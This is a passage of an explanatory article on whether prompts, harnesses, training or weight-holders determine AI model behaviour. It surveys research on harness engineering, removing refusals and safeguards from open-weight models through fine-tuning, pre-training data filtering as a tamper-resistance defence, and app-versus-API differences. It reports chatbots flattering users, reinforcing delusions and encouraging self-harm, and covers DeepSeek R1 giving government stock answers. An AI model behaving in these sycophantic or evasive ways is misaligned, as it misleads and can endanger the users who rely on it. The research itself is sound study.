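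Here $SS_H$ is the variation due to the harness alone, $SS_M$ is the variation due to the model alone, and $N$ is the number of combinations of model, harness and repeated run. A large interaction makes model rankings unreliable, but it doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models.

### From 69.7% to 77.0%

Zhang and colleagues first cite a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The result comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering* by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), who started with a harness whose only tool ran shell commands and had agents improve it over ten rounds. In each round, one agent attempted the tasks, another diagnosed the failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round checked those predictions, and the system reversed edits that had not worked. All three agents ran on GPT-5.4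 throughout, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model.

The rise is six or seven more tasks out of 89. It came from new tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), whereas the revised system prompt on its own lowered the score. The rise is therefore evidence that the harness sets behaviour, but not that the prompt does.

It is also probably too high, because Lin and colleagues tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to score it, and reported the best round. When they moved the finished harness to 500 tasks from another coding benchmark, success went from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The harness added between 5 and 10 points for models from three other families, but those tests used the original 89 tasks.

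Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether harness evolution does better than trying several times. They used a corrected version of the benchmark, three closed models and an equal budget for each approach. Without access to the tests that mark the tasks, the models averaged a 68.2% success rate. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five separate attempts and picked the one it judged best. It was 67.4% after five rounds of harness evolution. With test results available, as in the original experiment, evolution improved GPT-5.4's score by 2.7 points rather than 7.3.

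This test used fewer rounds and left out a component that gathers ideas from existing agents, so it was not an exact repeat. The method also did much better on the long, unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, where revising the harness separately for each game beat revising the attempts by 80%. Harness changes may help most where a task is new to the model and gives it frequent feedback.

Zhang and colleagues' practical recommendation is easier to defend than their thesis. They want every agent's score to come with a "Harness Card" listing, among other things, the agent's tools, its step limits, what it keeps in context, when it retries and how it checks its work. People who compare models should either run them all in one stated harness or run each in several. This would be sensible even if harnesses explained only a quarter of the variation, because a reader who doesn't know the harness can't tell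 how much of a score to credit to the model.

### Where "harness engineering" comes from

Researchers were redesigning harnesses before the term "harness engineering" was in use. Guo and colleagues credit *SWE-agent* (2024) with the first empirical demonstration that the interface between agent and computer matters. Redesigning that interface while keeping the model fixed substantially raised the model's score on real software problems.

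The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used the term in *My AI Adoption Journey*, published on 5 February 2026. He meant the habit of changing something whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the agent never makes that mistake again. He didn't know whether the industry already had a word for this. Sometimes he adds a line to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and sometimes he writes a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots, so that the agent can check its own work.

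Six days later OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), in which one of its engineers describes a team that had built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. When the company's coding agent failed, the team looked for a missing tool or document. They found that one huge instruction file crowded out the task, so they kept a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access in its context "effectively doesn't exist", which applies the role-play account's point about the prompt to a codebase.

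OpenAI's post has "harness" in its title but uses the word only once in the text, in the phrase "evaluation harnesses", which are programs for running tests. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes the single mention and raises the possibility that the term was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. Guo and colleagues trace the formula "model plus harness" to Hashimoto and OpenAI, but neither of their posts contains it.

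### Who is selling what

Several sources for this view have a commercial interest in it. Jerry Liu, whom Latent.Space quotes as writing "The Model Harness is Everything", runs LlamaIndex, which sells tools for building AI applications. Some of the figures that Zhang and colleagues collect come from Morph, LangChain and Vercel, which sell to the same customers. Latent.Space advertises a conference track on harness engineering in the same issue that weighs the debate.

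The model companies have the opposite commercial interest, but neither interest explains everyone's position. Hashimoto says he doesn't work for, invest in or advise any AI company, and Lopopolo makes his case for tools and documents as an OpenAI employee. Commercial interest is a good reason to discount a figure from a company's own website until someone else reproduces it, but it doesn't show which side is right.

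### What the view predicts

If prompts set character, the vendor's app and its API should seem like different assistants whenever the app adds long hidden instructions, and copying those instructions into the API should remove most of the difference. A user-written persona file should work nearly as well as training the persona into the weights. Two vendors' models should sound more alike with the same detailed persona than one model does with two different personas. The training view predicts that more of each model's default manner would show through the persona.

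If harnesses set competence, changing the harness should move an agent's score at least as much as switching between models of similar strength, and should sometimes change which model scores higher. The effect should be small on tasks that take only a step or two. It should also persist as models improve, whereas Cherny and Brown expect it to shrink. Moving to another host changes neither the prompt nor the harness, so behaviour should hardly change on this view, as on the training view.

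Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be refuted if an experiment on long tasks, with comparable models and several harnesses, found that the average variance between models exceeded the average variance between harnesses.

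## The view that whoever holds the weights decides

The first two views disagree about which layer matters most, but supporters of a third view think it matters more who can change the layers. Once a vendor has published a model's weights, anybody with suitable hardware can retrain the model, rewrite its prompt and replace its harness, so the vendor's choices are only defaults. This view is compatible with either of the others, because whoever holds the weights controls both the prompt and any further training.

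Some developers and many safety researchers agree that whoever holds a model's weights decides what it does. The developers welcome this because they think users have a right to a tool that does what they ask. The researchers see it as a risk that current methods can't manage.

### What a download adds

A customer of a vendor's API already writes the system prompt and the harness. Somebody with the weights can do four more things:

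- Change the chat template.
- Retrain the model in any way. Some vendors let API customers fine-tune a closed model, but only through the vendor's own service.
- Keep one version for ever.
- Run the model without the vendor's filters, logs or updates.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to illustrate the permanence of an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that now has over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. This permanence helps a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment in five years, but it also means that a user whose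 copy has a dangerous fault keeps the fault until they replace the copy themselves.

If this view is right, two copies of a model with the same name may behave very differently, depending on what each holder has changed. The view gives no reason to expect differences between unmodified copies, so its practical importance depends on how many people run modified ones.

### The argument for a steerable tool

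Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models* (2023), defends chat models that don't refuse requests. He makes such models himself, including a family called Dolphin.

He argues that no single set of values is correct, and that every country, party and religion should be able to have its own model. Open chat models at the time learned largely from ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up OpenAI's choices, which he describes as American and politically progressive. He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel whose characters do terrible things. He appeals to ownership too, comparing the model to a toaster or a car: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He thinks that people who want to build their own values into a model need to start from one without somebody else's.

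Hartford accepts some limits. He thinks that a public chatbot should resist giving dangerous answers, and that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife.

The ownership argument works well when a refusal affects only the user. It is weaker when the output could hurt somebody else, because blaming the user afterwards doesn't prevent the harm. The argument about starting points now looks doubtful too, because Maiya and colleagues trained eleven new characters into models that already had a vendor's assistant character, and the new characters mostly persisted.

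Nous Research, a company that fine-tunes open-weight models, takes a position close to Hartford's. Its *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) calls the model "neutrally-aligned" and contrasts it with commercial models that may refuse instructions on moral grounds. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on about five million examples to make the largest Hermes 4 model.

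To measure refusals, they wrote 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. A higher score generally means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned first and 43.2 when it didn't. Llama 3.1 405B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 21.7, and gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6.

Being "neutral" still involves choices. The requests fall into 32 categories, and in three of them (harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm) a model earns points for refusing. Nous has therefore set different limits from Meta's, and people who download Hermes 4 get Nous's defaults.

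### One word in the template

In the Llama 3 template, each turn begins with a label for the speaker, and the model's label is "assistant". Teknium and colleagues also tried replacing that label with "me", which an API customer can't normally do. With the new label and a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often wrote in the first person as the user's equal, with fewer disclaimers and a steadier voice.

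Hermes 4 learned to reply only after the "assistant" label, so the label probably became one of the cues for behaving like an assistant. One would expect something similar under either the persona selection model or the role-play account.

The evidence is thin, though. Teknium and colleagues changed the label and the system prompt together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and they describe the result without giving numbers. They also report that Hermes 4 reacted much more strongly than the models they compared it with. If so, how much someone who holds the weights gains by editing the template depends on how others trained the model.

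### The argument for limits that last

Casper and colleagues value open-weight models for research and for spreading power more widely, and they hope for a mix of open and closed development. But they worry that vendors of closed models rely on a combination of training, filters and enforced rules of use, most of which stops working once a model is downloaded. The holder can switch off the filters, and the vendor can't enforce rules on people it can't see. The original training remains, but the holder can undo it with further training.

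They conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the work needed to remove them. When outside teams tested defences that vendors could add in post-training, the best lasted for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights.

The paper lists sixteen open problems, from choosing safer training data to working out which original a modified copy came from. Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of popular models from ten organisations, looking for methods that would still matter after a model was downloaded. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what hostile fine-tuning could do to it, and none of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have used methods they didn't report.

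### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

If post-training only suppresses something a model learned in pre-training, fine-tuning can easily bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a limit lasts longer if the model never learns the material. The test material was biology that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

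O'Brien and colleagues first searched every training document for a list of terms, then used a small classifier to choose which documents containing at least two of the terms to remove. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

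The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the stand-in questions, they scored at about chance when the test did not list possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

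A filtered model can still use the missing information if a document in its context supplies it, and none of the defences in the study withstood every attack. Filtering also seems not to work for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question but not to produce toxic text. They admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, but they expect the cost of collecting good training text to be a bigger obstacle, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

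These results suggest that the third view is right about some kinds of behaviour and overstated for others. A holder can change a model's tone, character and refusals fairly cheaply, so the vendor's choices about these are defaults. But a holder has to supply any specialised knowledge the vendor left out, and very few could afford to repeat the pre-training.

Two papers from late 2026 complicate the result. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and trained a model against a subject during pre-training, using medicine as the example. With a billion weights, the model then needed over twenty times as much medical text as a model whose data had only been filtered to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

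*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions the explanation for why filtering works. Let $\mathcal{D}_H$ be the harmful data and $\Theta$ the weights after training. If the filter removes all of that data, then

$$I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta) = 0$$

which means that the weights contain no information about the removed sample. This doesn't determine how quickly the model would learn the material later. The paper demonstrates the point on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rewriting some of one model's weights in an equivalent form, which left its outputs the same, changed which of two models relearned faster. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore depend partly on how the attacker fine-tunes the model, though the new result covers only particular runs and a limited training budget.

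### What holders do in practice

Most open-weight models are on the website Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A small share of these are models that somebody has deliberately altered to stop them refusing requests. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 originals from the previous 26 months and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, together about 0.4% of the site. They found candidates mainly by keyword search and had a language model sort them, with no human check. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), using a different method, counted 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, or up to 1.7%. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few very popular models may have raised that average a lot.

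People tend to use whichever altered model is easiest to install. Garcia and colleagues identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and Hartford's Dolphin family powers 30% of them. The researchers attribute this mainly to a popular model library that lets a developer add Dolphin with a single command. The number of new applications also rose at about the time the library matured, before the sharpest increase in new altered models.

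People also modify models for reasons that have nothing to do with refusals. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined download records up to August 2025 for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They found that organisations that quantize, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models, or build artistic adapters for them, had become much more popular. The records cover image and speech models as well as text. Among models less than a year old, the most downloaded developer was a community account that repackages other people's models for a desktop program, with 16.4% of downloads against 9.6% for DeepSeek.

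The vendors' main releases are still very popular. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026. About three quarters were of models with fewer than ten billion weights. But they explain that downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated tests may download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count.

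Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many users keep the default template, prompt or sampling settings. Download figures suggest that many people run a copy that someone else has changed, and that far fewer make the changes. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies that Garcia and colleagues found. So the person who decides is often an intermediary, such as a fine-tuner, repackager or host, and the user gets the intermediary's defaults instead of the vendor's.

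### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's guidelines to its AI Act contain the most explicit rule on this point. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

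Somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the test as a comparison of computing power:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The law firm Freshfields says the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

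Very few modifiers will reach the main threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. DeepSeek V4 was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so anyone fine-tuning all of its weights would need over ten trillion to become a provider. Nous used 56 billion tokens for Hermes 4. At the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, the largest Hermes 4 model took about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 4% of the fallback limit for models with systemic risk.

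The rule therefore doesn't depend on how much a model's behaviour changes. A developer can give a model a new character or remove its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and usually takes on none of a provider's duties by doing so. The original vendor remains the provider of the original model but has no control over the altered copy. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so other laws still apply to the developer. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

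These were the Commission's answers as of April 2026. In June the Council of the EU gave final approval to simpler AI rules (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*), so a modifier near the threshold should check the current guidelines. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

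## Whether the vendor's app, its API and the downloaded model behave alike

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, while most people use an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user too much. In 96% of those studies, researchers mainly used APIs. Their findings also apply to app users if the model behaves the same way through both routes. But if an app's hidden instructions matter as much as the prompt view implies, most users never see the behaviour these studies describe.

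### The same questions by two routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the app and API versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They sent identical questions to both within seconds of each other, five times each, with a new chat for every question and with memory and tools switched off. Gemini's app has no switch for web search, so they asked the model not to use it. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six measure general ability, and the others measure social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy.

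On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The gap varied much more between tasks. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and in two of those the app did better. These are the three largest gaps, with two others for comparison:

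| System | Test | API | App |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Filling a blank with the right one of two names or things | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | Sycophancy | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | School science questions | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Choosing how a passage continues | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. It pairs each post with a version of the same story told from the other person's side. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku did this in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app.

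This test contributes a lot to the headline figure, although it hardly measures accuracy in the usual sense. The average gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. So the apps were slightly worse at answering questions and, in most cases, clearly more agreeable.

GPT-5.4's result on the blank-filling test is harder to explain. Its answers were also less consistent in the app, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 77.5% of the time, compared with 95.9% through the API. The app may sometimes have skipped the reasoning stage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning turned off.

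Whether systems are tested through the app or the API can also change which one looks best. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by API score and again by app score, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. The low average therefore comes partly from near-ties, which a difference of one or two points can reorder. The reordering is still a problem for anyone who chooses a chatbot by a narrow lead on a leaderboard.

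### Copying the app's instructions into the API

For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues repeated the API test with a system prompt before each question, using publicly circulated texts said to be the vendors' own prompts. The added prompt lowered the API's agreement between repeated attempts from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. But the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4.

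Ignoring direction hides something, though. Let $a_c$ be the API's score and $u_c$ the app's score for combination $c$. There are 45 combinations, and two ways to average the gap:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_c (a_c - u_c), \qquad \text{mean size of gap} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_c |a_c - u_c|$$

Across the 45 results that Wang and colleagues published, adding the prompts reduces the first average from 3.4 points to about 0.5 but slightly raises the second, from 3.8 to 4.2. Their own figures of 6.5 and 6.4 are higher, presumably because they averaged over individual questions, but there is no real improvement in those either. The circulated prompts therefore lowered the API's scores by about as much as the app's software does, but on different tasks.

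For example, GPT-5.4's score on the sycophancy test dropped from 84.8% to 73.4% with the prompt, close to the app's 75.6%. Claude Opus's score rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from its app's 68.1%. GPT-5.3's score at choosing how a passage continues fell to 63.0%, a drop that people using the app would not have seen.

A system prompt can cause changes of the right size, but these prompts don't reproduce the apps' behavior. They may be incomplete or out of date, so Wang and colleagues treat the test as a rough check. It is only weak evidence against the idea that system prompts explain the difference. Sampling settings look like a less promising explanation. Changing the temperature or top-p made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight.

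### Flattery in four apps

Klem and Peters studied sycophancy in more detail, using 57,000 responses and more posts from the same Reddit forum. They counted how often each system took both sides of a dispute. In replies to people whom the forum had judged at fault, they also counted how often it affirmed the writer's feelings or behaviour, softened criticism, and accepted the writer's account of the situation. The table shows each system's average rate across these four behaviours.

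| System | API | App |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Not all of this is bad behaviour, since softening criticism can be ordinary politeness. Taking both sides is the clearest fault, and DeepSeek went strongly against the pattern on that measure. It took both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the API and 43.0% in the app, the largest difference in the study. Random sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because Klem and Peters ran every app question three times, and a second set of API answers at a temperature of zero led to the same conclusion.

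The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's app may reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, where the company is based. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSeek makes both products. A hidden instruction or some other setting in the app seems more likely, but the researchers can't identify one with their study design.

Both studies tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but their results for GPT-5.3 differ. According to Klem and Peters, ChatGPT-5.3 took both sides 24.2 points more often in the app than through the API. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of paired posts with GPT-5.3 Instant and found that it did so 3.0 points less often in the app, a difference that could be chance. Their study used business accounts and only 100 pairs, while Klem and Peters used 1,000 pairs and told the models to give a verdict without any explanation. Whatever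 the reason for the different results, neither gap can be a fixed property of the model.

### Long conversations about delusions

Testing a chatbot with a single question may miss what happens in a long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in the autumn of 2025. They tested 14 opening messages, mostly from a person sliding into mania or a conspiracy theory, on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user and was told to be trusting and easily led. For the app conversations, research assistants copied the messages between Kimi K2 and the app by hand.

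Two assistants then graded every reply. They marked each instance of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and each instance of bad behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
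| All bad behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All good behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, and almost never suggested outside help there. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, but the difference in bad behaviour, 0.31, is smaller than the standard error of either figure (0.65 for the API and 0.42 for the app). With 14 conversations in each column, only the GPT-4o difference is large enough to trust. The graders' scores agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

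The gap between GPT-4o's app and API versions closed by about the fifteenth turn of the conversation. The API version reinforced delusions and heightened the emotional intensity from the start, whereas the app version began more cautiously and got worse. One possible explanation is that the app began with something that encouraged caution, such as a hidden instruction, and the growing conversation gradually outweighed it. The role-play account predicts that sort of drift. However, a difference in fine-tuning might produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

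### When a name stays and the model changes

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 API results from October 2025 with results the test's creator had collected in August. Both sets used the same 14 openings and the same model name in the API, and GPT-5 graded both. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but good outweighed bad by a similar margin in October. GPT-4o's API results stayed about the same.

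According to OpenAI's documentation, the name gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". OpenAI can therefore replace the model behind the name, and a program that uses it will start getting different behaviour without any change to its own code. Such a replacement probably explains the reversal, though a new hidden instruction could also have caused it.

An app can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API consistently scored 75, but the web version averaged 5.5, with a mixture of zeros and partial scores. Other models also differed between the API and the web, though not always in the same direction. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the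 web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

By October 2025, outsiders could not rerun the August test on the August version of gpt-5-chat-latest. A downloaded model avoids this problem.

### Moderation

Vendors have sometimes put safeguards in an app and left them out of the API. In 2024, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reported that Google had restricted answers about elections in Gemini's web version but not in its API. A filter in the app could by itself explain this difference.

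The evidence for a general difference in moderation is weaker. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive questions and statements, on topics including religion, politics, hate speech and sexuality, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes during one week in October 2025. Two researchers and two AI judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or more hedged with warnings, or whether the two were equally moderated or not moderated at all.

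| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive than the APIs, because every judge leaned that way. But the human judges saw a difference between the app and API answers in only one in ten Gemini pairs and one in 25 ChatGPT pairs, and their tendency to rate the app as more restrictive rests on two questions for each model. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the judge. For ChatGPT, Claude Haiku, a model judge, agreed with the humans about moderation only 14% of the time.

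The comparison is also flawed because the same short instruction about responding to statements went in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the app. Models may treat instructions in those two positions differently.

The difference in length is easier to trust because measuring it doesn't require a judge. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters in the app and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. A filter that only blocked answers wouldn't double their length, so something else about the two ChatGPT products must have differed, such as the system prompt, the settings or the model itself.

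### The limit of tests on closed models

Nobody outside a closed vendor can confirm that its app and API run the same weights, and better design can't fix this problem for any of these studies. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the API name that seemed closest, and call this their central limitation. Kirgis and colleagues relied on OpenAI's documentation, and point out that even two versions of one model may differ in fine-tuning, precision or filters. OpenAI has also said it may route sensitive conversations in the app to a different model.

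A difference in behaviour between a closed app and its API is therefore good evidence that the products differ, but much weaker evidence of why. If both use the same weights, the surrounding software causes the difference, as the prompt view holds. If the weights differ, training may explain all of it. With open weights, researchers can remove the vendor's software completely and see which behaviour remains.

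### DeepSeek's filters and its trained refusals

DeepSeek provided a good test in January 2025, when its app became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Fortune (2025) reported that the app was giving many people outside China their first experience of Chinese censorship. Some users concluded that the censorship was only in the app and would disappear if they ran the model themselves.

A filter can reject a question before the model reads it, or replace an answer on the screen with a stock apology, as DeepSeek's app did. A trained refusal comes from the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against thinking of post-training as a detachable safety layer. Post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals too.

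WIRED found that DeepSeek used both methods, according to Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. When the model ran locally, where DeepSeek's filters don't apply, its visible reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution. TechCrunch also found clear censorship in a copy hosted by the American company Groq.

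DeepSeek's own API also has a filter, though it seems light. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, through that API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each the subject of at least one article that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight came back blank. The error message must come from the software around the model, but the source of the blanks is less certain.

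In another 72 cases, about 11%, R1's reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer included none of that discussion. None of the 20 comparison topics, all unrelated to China, produced any of these results. Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek hasn't explained whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer, so an API test can't show whether those 72 evasions came from the weights.

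### How much of the refusal is in the weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the downloadable model on a much larger scale. They gathered questions about sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that three other models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count. They put the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 English questions that it did not answer properly.

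R1 refused outright on 2.7% of the set. On the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government. For example, when asked for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China and predicted reunification under the Communist Party.

Naseh and colleagues chose these questions because R1 refused them, so they can't be used to estimate how often R1 refuses in general. To measure that more fairly, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 refused or gave a stock answer to every question on 66 topics, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

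The original 10,030 questions are more useful for comparing R1 with other models and languages:

| Model and language | Refusals and stock answers |
| --- | --- |
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese translation | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean translation | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi translation | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

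DeepSeek-V3 is the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. DeepSeek released the two models less than a month apart and had the same government to satisfy with both. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's servers, where it gave stock answers to 12.9% of the questions and refused another 0.5%. Some gap between the models was inevitable, because the set contains only questions that R1 had failed. But a gap this large still suggests that most of R1's refusals came from its own post-training, not from the text that both models had learned from.

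DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples derived from R1. They learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming but almost none of its political behaviour. A few examples can be enough to pass on refusals. When Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan, it refused or gave a stock answer to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's training examples therefore presumably contained very few answers of that kind.

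Anyone who says they have "run DeepSeek R1 at home" has probably run one of the distilled models, because the full model is far too large for a laptop. The distilled models would answer nearly all of these questions. Most of their few refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is also the first thing many people ask about, so a quick test can make a small local copy look much more restricted than it is.

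The figures from Naseh and colleagues can't be compared with those from Qiu and colleagues to measure what the API adds, because the two studies used different questions, languages and definitions of failure. A stock answer that mentioned Taiwan would count as a failure in the first study but pass in the second.

Even so, R1 supports the training view's prediction that political refusals would persist when users ran the model on their own machines instead of through the app. It also supports the view that whoever holds the weights decides how the model behaves. An outside company later retrained R1 to answer the political questions it had refused, which was possible only because DeepSeek had released the weights. An API customer could have avoided the app's filter but not the trained refusals.

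### Newer Chinese models

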